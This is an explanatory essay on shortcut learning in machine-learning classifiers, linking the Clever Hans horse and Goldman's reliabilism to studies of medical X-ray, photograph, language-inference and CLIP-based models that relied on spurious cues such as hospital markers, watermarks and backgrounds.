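# Models that are right for the wrong reasons, and whether reliability is enough to justify trusting them

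## Clever Hans, classifiers and reliabilism

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that, around 1904, appeared to do arithmetic, read German and tell the time. He could do none of these things, but had learned to start and stop tapping his hoof in response to small movements that his questioners made without knowing it. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for programs that give right answers, often very dependably, by relying on a cue other than what they were asked about. Such programs raise a question in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and belief. If a source is right nine times out of ten, is that enough to justify believing it, or does the believer also need some idea of what its answers depend on?

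### The horse

Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had taught him for four years, using a counting frame, number cards and carrots as rewards. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. For the factors of 28 he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He spelled words using a table that gave each letter a pair of numbers. Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who eventually explained Hans's performance, reports in *Clever Hans* (1911) that experienced educators put the horse at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

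Many people suspected fraud, but von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to determine whether von Osten was using tricks, by which they meant intentional signals. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, and they saw no signals. They reported that there were no tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", reasoning that the circus manager knew the usual training signals and would have spotted one whether or not von Osten meant to give it.

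The commission had not ruled out unfamiliar signs, and it asked for a proper investigation. Much of the public still took its report to mean that the horse could think. If Stumpf suspected any sign, it was a faint whisper through the nose. He did not believe a horse could see a movement that a circus manager had missed.

The commission had tried something close to the right test. One man gave Hans a number and left, and then von Osten, who had not heard it, came in and asked for a calculation with it. Hans mostly tapped the original number instead of the result, but even that looked impressive. Pfungst later suggested, without being sure, that Hans was responding to one of the other people present who had the number in mind.

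Pfungst and Stumpf began their own tests that October. If Hans could read and calculate, it should not matter whether the questioner knew the answer. So Pfungst showed Hans number cards that only Hans could see, and alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that fatigue or a bad mood could not explain the failures. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 when he did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men knew both numbers and asked again, he got 29 of 31.

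Von Osten had an explanation ready. Hans, he held, could tell when a questioner was ignorant, lost respect for him and played about. The next experiment dealt with that, because this time the questioner did know the answer. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinkers and stood where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. (Another 11 trials were doubtful, because he strained so hard to look round.)

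In earlier trials, Hans had worn smaller blinkers and could sometimes see past them. In about a third of those trials, nobody could tell whether he had. He did well in these doubtful trials, and because von Osten had counted them as trials without sight, Hans seemed not to need to see anyone.

Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head made a tiny jerk upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. If Pfungst stooped to write a note, Hans started tapping without a question. Pfungst could get his answer even with his back turned, so later retellings in which Hans reads facial expressions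 have the cue slightly wrong.

Pfungst did all this without learning anything about what went on inside the horse. He changed one condition at a time and counted right answers. But he knew which conditions to change because he already suspected that the answers came from the people present, and he had a list of senses to check: sight, then hearing, smell and touch, and failing those some unknown sense. Another month of ordinary demonstrations would not have shown where the answers came from, because the questioner would nearly always have known the answer and stood in plain view, and Hans would have kept answering correctly.

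### How a classifier is trained and scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an X-ray, to a category. In machine learning, developers collect examples that people have already labelled (these X-rays show pneumonia, those do not) instead of writing the classifier's rule by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that a model learning to sort waterbirds from landbirds gets pictures and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. If most of the waterbirds have water behind them, a rule based on the water will also reduce the model's errors.

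Developers then need to know whether the rule works on new examples, since a model could match every training label by memorising the examples. They shuffle the collection at the start, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. This is called a held-out test, and its usual score is accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right. It is a good way to catch memorising.

Testing a model on a randomly held-out part of its dataset is a poor way to catch a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the model was meant to rely on. (Philosophers and engineers disagree about exactly which features count as shortcuts.) Because chance decides which examples go into the training set and which go into the test set, a coincidental correlation in one set appears in the other at about the same strength.

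Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to classify pictures as stars or moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. But when position was no longer tied to shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to sort the pictures by position.

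At least three rules fit the original pictures: sort by shape, sort by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three score well on a held-out test, and adding more pictures of the same kind does not help. Geirhos and colleagues judge that even very large real-world datasets usually have this problem. Separating the rules requires pictures on which they give different answers, such as one with a star where the moons used to be. Pfungst did the equivalent when he put the right answer on a card and kept the questioner from knowing it. A held-out test is more like repeating von Osten's demonstrations under the same conditions.

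### Goldman's theory of justified belief

Under one of the most influential theories of justification, a person who believes the output of such a program may be justified if its score is high enough. Philosophers had often assumed that a person with a justified belief could state the justification. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) drops that assumption and looks at how beliefs are formed. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified ones. Goldman proposed that this is because the first group of processes produces many errors and the second mostly produces truths.

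Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, has two main clauses. A belief that comes straight from a process such as perception is justified if the process is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. A belief inferred from other beliefs is justified if those beliefs were themselves justified and that kind of inference usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. The process need not be perfect. Goldman deliberately left vague how reliable it must be, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) says the required proportion of true beliefs is presumably well above one half.

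On this account, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. Goldman's example is someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence but has since forgotten the evidence. That person may be unable to defend the belief, but it is still justified.

But Goldman added a limit late in the paper. Suppose Jones's memories of being seven are accurate, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, lie and tell him they are false. If Jones goes on believing his memories, Goldman counts those beliefs as unjustified, because Jones would have given them up if he had properly used the evidence he already had. A doctor who has read a credible warning about a classifier is in something like Jones's position, unlike one who has heard nothing against it.

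Goldman also noted that people mostly assume the success rate they have observed will hold in the long run and in other realistic situations. That assumption seems fairly safe for eyesight but is much less safe for a classifier that relies on a shortcut, because a change in the cue can change the success rate.

None of this is yet a theory of knowledge, because a justified belief can be false, and nobody can know something false. The philosopher Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that even a justified true belief may not be knowledge. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) describes a man who believes that his cousin is in town because he thinks he saw him walking about. The cousin is in town, but the man saw the cousin's twin. The man's eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, but he was right by luck, and most philosophers would deny that he knew.

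Some reliabilists have also offered theories of knowledge. The simplest version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* counts any true belief from a reliable process as knowledge, and the twin is a problem for it. Goldman's 1979 theory is only about justification, and he allowed that a justified belief may fail to be knowledge for some further reason. So whether a doctor is justified in believing a classifier's output is a separate question from whether the doctor thereby knows that the patient is ill.

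The attraction of reliabilism for machine learning is plain enough. Nobody can read the reasons for a diagnosis off millions of adjusted numbers, and if justification required reasons of that kind, hardly anyone would be justified in believing these programs. Smart and colleagues argue that people who use them have, in effect, adopted reliabilism already. They compare the programs to an expert bird-watcher who identifies a flycatcher at a glance and cannot say in any detail how. (What they find missing, despite their title, is moral justification for using models where the stakes are high. On the justification of belief they side with the reliabilists.)

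*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) illustrates the same appeal with numbers. If a model is right in 90% of the relevant cases, a person who believes whatever it outputs will form true beliefs 90% of the time. Developers also measure accuracy anyway. Pure reliabilism is the view that reliability alone justifies belief in a model's output, with no need to know how the model works.

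Reliabilism's defenders do not treat a good test score as proof of reliability. Vandenburgh notes that they urge caution because models are often less accurate in use than on curated test sets, and Smart and colleagues want users to keep checking that a model still fits the people it serves. This advice is about how to measure reliability, and it leaves open whether reliability is enough to justify trusting a model.

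### Two hospitals and a marker

Hans is an easy case for reliabilism. He was right at least nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, and at most one time in ten when the questioner did not. Anyone who needed an answer from him would nearly always have formed a false belief, and reliabilism implies, as it should, that the belief would have been unjustified. Classifiers are a harder case because they can be right even when the user does not know the answer.

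In an invented example, hospitals A and B each send 1,000 chest X-rays, one per patient, to a laboratory. 900 of A's patients have pneumonia, and 100 of B's do. Every X-ray from A has a small marker in one corner, and none of the X-rays from B do. The laboratory trains a classifier on part of this collection, and it learns to output "pneumonia" if the marker is there and "no pneumonia" if it is not, regardless of what the lungs look like.

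This rule is right about A's 900 patients with pneumonia and B's 900 patients without it, so it is correct for 1,800 of the 2,000 patients, or 90%. If the laboratory shuffled the X-rays before training and held some back, the rule will also score about 90% on the held-back X-rays. A doctor who has seen that score but doesn't know about the marker reads "pneumonia" on the screen and believes it. Does 90% accuracy justify the doctor's belief?

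## Medical image classifiers that read the wrong features

The example of the two hospitals and their marker is a simplified version of a real study. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of providers in Indiana. The researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one or two of these sources, then ran an external test, which uses X-rays from a source that supplied no training data. As far as they knew, nobody had tested X-ray classifiers this way before.

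### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The three sites had very different patients. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, against 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's all came from outpatients. The labelling also differed. At Mount Sinai, a program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility.

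Zech and colleagues scored their classifiers by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.0. A classifier trained only at NIH scored 0.750 on held-out X-rays from NIH and 0.695 on X-rays from Mount Sinai. One trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Both scored slightly lower on X-rays from Indiana than on those from the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to distinguish those drops from chance.

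These losses are fairly modest. A third classifier, trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai, produced an odd result. It scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals mixed together, far better than either of the others had scored on X-rays from its own hospital. But when tested on each hospital's X-rays separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the classifiers trained at one hospital. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

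A model can do better on the mixture than on either part because, in the mixture, most pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without it come from different hospitals. About 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray therefore puts most pairs in the right order without using the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for this rule.

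To use this rule, a classifier has to be able to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. The researchers trained a network to do only that. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

The best-known detail of the study is the laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to label left or right. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) summarises the finding as a pneumonia model that inferred the hospital from these markers. The original paper's evidence is less direct, because the heatmaps that highlight the markers came from a network trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia classifier. That network could also identify the hospital without the markers. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, and an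 average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that the hospitals' settings, image processing or file compression left traces throughout the image, in which case covering the marker would not have helped much.

Training and using a classifier at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from the wards and those from the emergency department, and got all 6,254 test images right. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia classifier could also use the department as a shortcut. The researchers had to look through the images to find out how the network could tell them apart. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's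 X-rays with the colours inverted, so that air looked white.

This evidence doesn't prove that a pneumonia classifier uses which hospital an image came from when it can. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
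|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana scores are uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, so small differences between them mean little. But in all four uneven datasets the held-out score was clearly higher than the Indiana score, and in the balanced one it was not. This is better evidence than the original external test, because the researchers created the shortcut themselves and made no other deliberate changes. A developer who had only the held-out scores would have chosen the first classifier, which did worst in Indiana.

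### Covid-19 X-rays from two sources

The hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis in Zech's data, but in many of the datasets that researchers assembled early in the pandemic to detect Covid-19, the source of the X-ray predicted it perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that several prominent papers had used datasets built in much the same way. The positive X-rays came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 images that its curators had taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative ones came from an NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays taken between 1992 and 2015. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, where the team worked. The usual methods of correcting for differences between sources fail because no source contains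 both positive and negative cases.

DeGrave and colleagues did not have the exact models from those papers, so they rebuilt the dataset and trained classifiers on it in the same way. They eventually used ten network designs, three of which other groups had made specifically for Covid-19. Their main classifier had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays, but only 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

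The paper describes this as losing half of the model's predictive performance, which is about right if one counts from 0.5, the score for guessing. (The Allen School's article says that accuracy fell by half, which is a different and much worse result.)

The Valencia X-rays belonged to a second dataset, which the researchers built to be fairer. Its positive and negative images came from the same region, but the negatives were all from one hospital, the positives were from several, and the two collections covered different periods. They expected a classifier trained on this dataset to learn fewer shortcuts. It too scored above 0.99 on held-out images, but 0.70 on the first dataset.

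A drop like this can occur even when a classifier has learned the real signs of Covid-19. Scientific papers tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, whereas a patient in Valencia counted as positive because of a laboratory test and might have had normal-looking lungs, in which case the classifier would miss them. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Valencia images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 counted as positive. The drop remained, as it did when they tried simpler networks.

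The researchers then used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, arrows drawn on figures in scientific papers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Saliency maps have their own problems, and the researchers did not rely on them alone.

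For a more direct test, they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, changing nothing else. Before the swap, the classifier's output for the negative image corresponded to about a one-in-a-million probability of Covid-19. Afterward, it corresponded to almost exactly 50%. To check that this wasn't just the effect of pasting something into the image, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the output more. The positive image's output fell by more than any random patch lowered it, but the probability was still almost 99%. The marker evidently had a large effect, but the classifier also used other features of the image.

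Removing the markers didn't solve the problem. DeGrave reports that the team cropped every image to its central 75%, which removed most of the text, and retrained the classifiers. The retrained classifiers did no better on external X-rays. The team guesses that the images contained many redundant shortcuts, so a classifier that lost one could use another.

Another shortcut was the patient's position. The shoulders tended to be at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, the classifier's odds of Covid-19 rose more than 600-fold, although they started so low that the probability was still under 1%.

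This difference in position held in both datasets. A classifier that relied on it would keep some of its success on the other dataset, which would raise its score on an external test. The pattern in X-ray beam direction, however, reversed between the datasets. In the first, 26% of images from the positive source were taken from front to back, against 40% from the negative source. In the second, the figures were 58% and 5%. A classifier that had learned the first pattern would make errors on the second dataset, and its external score would fall.

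So the 0.76 may be partly due to shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of Covid-19, though they inferred this and did not measure it. Half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals. They judged that some of the rest came from position and probably also from sex, since men were more often positive in both datasets and the same kind of network could recognise a patient's sex very accurately. They did not directly test whether the Covid-19 classifiers used sex.

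Better data helped more than cropping did. For a third dataset, the team took positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals over the same period. This dataset had about a twentieth as many images as the second, but a classifier trained on it scored 0.80 on the first dataset instead of 0.70, and its held-out and external scores were close. Its saliency maps highlighted the lungs more, though they still highlighted other areas.

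These models seem to have harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because hospitals diagnosed Covid-19 with laboratory tests. Several hospitals did install one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Hip fractures in matched patients

An external test needs data from somewhere else, but Badgeley, Zech and colleagues were able to find a shortcut with X-rays from just one hospital system by changing which patients they compared (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019).

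The study used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture according to the radiologists' notes. Its classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. But networks could also use the X-rays to predict all 19 other variables the researchers tried better than chance, including the patient's age, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79) and which of the two most common scanners had taken the picture (AUC 1.00). Most of these variables were associated with fracture, which makes sense because a patient who has fallen and may have broken a hip gets different care from one with a long-standing ache. The hospital's records of how it had handled the patient predicted fracture better than the X-ray did, with an AUC of 0.89.

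The researchers then made harder test sets by pairing each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, taken from a patient who was as similar as possible in certain respects. If the classifier was detecting broken bone, the pairing should have made little difference to its performance.

The classifier scored 0.77 when the comparison patients were chosen at random and 0.76 when they were matched by age and sex. Matching by body mass index, pain and recent falls as well lowered the score to 0.67. Adding the scanner, department, priority and other details of hospital care lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A careful developer might have checked only for age and sex and concluded that the classifier was fine.

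Some models pass the same test. Badgeley and colleagues applied it to a hip-fracture classifier that Gale and colleagues had built with X-rays from Adelaide, Australia, and the classifier's AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer details to match on in this case, so they could have missed a shortcut, but a shortcut probably doesn't account for much of such a high score.

Gale's group trained on about twice as many X-rays, with a much higher fracture rate, and first used another network to crop each image to the hip joint and keep it at high resolution. The simpler Mount Sinai classifier worked from a heavily compressed summary of each image and learned from only 572 X-rays with fractures. Its failure shows that a classifier can rely on the scanner when the fracture is hard to see and the scanner is easy to recognise, but it does not show that fracture classifiers generally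 do this.

Badgeley and colleagues also give a reason to care about shortcuts even in a model that is usually right. They say a program that makes the diagnosis entirely by itself can benefit from information about the patient and the hospital, whether or not anyone knows it uses that information. But a radiologist who combines the program's score with other evidence can count the same evidence twice. This happens if a woman has a high risk score that already reflects a recent fall, and the radiologist raises the estimate further because of the fall.

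They simulated this with a formula that combined the classifier's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The formula had an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that had learned from the image and the details together. With the hospital variables added, the figures were 0.90 and 0.91. Assuming independence therefore lowered the AUC slightly in both comparisons. No radiologists took part in the simulation.

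### Chest drains and surgical ink

Some shortcuts come from medical practice and are likely to be present in every hospital. A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax therefore show a drain, which is much easier to spot than a thin rim of air.

Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a classifier trained to detect pneumothorax could instead learn to detect the chest drain used to treat it, and that such a model might work well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, those with a pneumothorax but no drain yet.

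Oakden-Rayner and colleagues confirmed in 2020 that pneumothorax classifiers relied on drains. DeGrave describes their method as subgroup analysis, which means scoring a classifier separately on different kinds of patient, in this case those with and without a drain. This doesn't require a second hospital, but somebody has to suspect that the classifier relies on drains and record which test images contain one.

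Winkler and colleagues used an even simpler design in 2019 to study skin cancer. Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet ink before removing it, so ink may be associated with melanoma in the training photographs. The researchers took a program already approved for sale in Europe and compared its outputs for the same moles before and after someone marked the patient's skin with ink. The program relied partly on the ink. Because the mole was the same each time, little else could explain the change in output. Of these studies, this one is the closest to Pfungst's test with Hans's blinkers.

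In practice, ink does harm by causing false alarms. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites earlier work in which a model rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were markings next to them. This significantly lowered the model's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared. The paper's own dataset still included photographs with surgical markings, on the grounds that every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal, so there were no benign moles to misclassify. However, the paper acknowledges a theoretical risk that dermatologists outline thicker melanomas more often.

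### Checking the data before training

These studies are several years old, and the classifiers in them are not ones a hospital would buy today. The Covid-19 models in particular had little practical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review, from a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable models for medical images. The paper gives shortcut learning as a major reason. It also offers developers free tools that screen a collection of chest X-rays for problems and flag images for a person to check before training.

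*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also examines the data instead of the finished classifier. A "shortcut detective" is a network that responds to one kind of shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If the detective can separate the Covid-19 X-rays in a dataset from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut, and a classifier trained on the dataset could learn to use the shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

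One of those three was BIMCV, the source of the positive X-rays in both the second and third of DeGrave's datasets. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the trouble arose when BIMCV's positive images were paired with negative ones from a different collection, and mostly went away when both came from BIMCV. A clean result, however, rules out only the shortcuts that somebody thought to build a detector for. A detector for sharpness, for example, will not pick up that one group of patients has higher shoulders.

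Newer systems still use wrong features. DeGrave's 2024 dissertation also examined a range of academic and commercial programs for classifying skin lesions. The programs relied partly on detailed features that dermatologists themselves use, but frequently also on medically irrelevant ones, including artefacts of how the photograph was taken.

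## The same failure in photographs, text and general-purpose models

Classifiers that sort everyday photographs or English sentences also rely on shortcuts. So do some of the large general-purpose models that developers now build other programs on, including medical ones.

### Wolves, horses and backgrounds

The best-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier's output was "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

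The experiment tested how people judged the classifier. The researchers showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Eight outputs were right, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them the same photographs with saliency maps, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

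Some of that change could have come from seeing the photographs a second time, since no group saw them again without the maps. The students also saw two errors that clearly suggested the model was relying on snow. If the test photographs had followed the same pattern as the training ones, the students would have had no such errors to learn from.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared two programs trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well by the usual score. One, a neural network, responded to the horse and its rider. The other, an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, responded mostly to the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming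 their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened this classifier's "horse" output and made almost no difference to the neural network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The tags were there because the photographs had been collected automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed this for many years. Since only a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, the classifier must have recognised many of the rest in some other way. A method that groups similar explanations showed that it also responded to riders and wooden hurdles.

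The same method found that the neural network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes, although it evidently recognised horses for good reasons. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs, and on pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the network's explanations by hand.

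Tags and padding are obviously irrelevant to what an object is, but backgrounds are a less clear case because people use them too. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how much backgrounds matter, using photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, were right about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

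The researchers also cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Of the networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way, the one with the best ImageNet score classified 85.4% of the pictures correctly when the new background came from the same class as the object, and 77.6% when it came from a random class. The comparison is fair because both sets of pictures were cut and pasted. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points across the ImageNet networks, and the more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. Even so, for 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a classifier output the background's class.

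Training on random backgrounds largely removed this dependence, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background is often good evidence of what the object is.

### Sentences

*Why Should I Trust You?* also reports an unstaged example from text. A classifier sorted posts from two internet newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, and scored 94.0% on held-out posts. On web pages about the same subjects it scored 57.3%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The posts contained headers and authors' names that were very informative but don't help classify web pages. When the researchers removed many such features by hand and retrained the classifier, its score fell to 88.6% on held-out posts and rose to 69.0% on web pages. As with Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifiers, the classifier with the higher held-out score did worse on data from a different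 source.

Researchers found a similar problem in natural language inference, a standard test of whether programs understand sentences. The program gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify the hypothesis as definitely true, definitely false or possibly true given the premise. To make the two main datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers paid workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

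In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can do the task properly without the premise, but the classifier was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

This was possible because the workers had habits. To contradict a premise, they often used words like "nobody" and "never", or said that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. They also mentioned cats a lot, probably because so many of the premises were about dogs. To write something possibly true, they often added a reason or purpose. To write something definitely true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of a true hypothesis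 mentioned animals outdoors.

Programs that were given both sentences seem to have used these cues too. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others, though the others may also be harder for different reasons. The cues are difficult to remove. Deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no", for example, makes "no" a sign that the answer is something else. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also score well on datasets written by language models.

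McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that a program might treat a hypothesis as true whenever all its words appear in the premise. This rule fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". But such cases are rare in MultiNLI's training data, where 2,158 examples fit the rule and only 261 go against it.

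In half of the examples in their test, HANS, this rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. They tested four programs, including BERT, which was then among the best language models and scored 84% on MultiNLI. All four were nearly always right when the rule was right. When the rule was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on examples that only swapped who did what to whom.

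The test is somewhat hard for people, but their errors differ from the models'. Paid workers scored 76%, and did about equally well whether the rule gave the right or wrong answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, which made it about 8% larger, and retrained the programs. With one partial exception, they did very well on HANS. BERT's MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a developer watching only that score would hardly have noticed the change.

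The repair was partly superficial. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled some of those types and failed on others. It got 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow, probably because the hypothesis did not follow in most of the passive sentences it had trained on. BERT is now a very old model, and its scores on HANS are weak evidence of what current language models can do.

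### Flaws inherited from a base model

In all these cases, the classifier learned its shortcut from labelled examples of the task. Many developers now start with a base model that another group has trained on a huge collection of data, without labels for any particular task. One such model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. For example, a developer who wants to sort trucks can train a small classifier on these lists with relatively few labelled photographs.

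The small classifier receives only the numbers, not the picture. If the numbers mostly reflect the writing in a picture and contain little information about the truck, the classifier will tend to rely on the writing, even if its developer chose the photographs carefully.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. They then trained a classifier on CLIP's numerical representations of images to tell eight kinds of truck apart. Its score fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they added a logo to every picture. The score of a comparable network trained with labels from the start fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. These figures are from the preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025.

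Kauffmann and colleagues blame the way CLIP was trained more than the data. Writing in a picture is very useful for matching the picture with a caption, so CLIP's training favours using it. Barlow Twins, a base model trained by a different method, wasn't affected by the logo, but in photographs of fish it responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. A classifier built on it to recognise 16 kinds of fish scored 83.1%, but only 75.6% on a balanced set of photographs that all had people in them.

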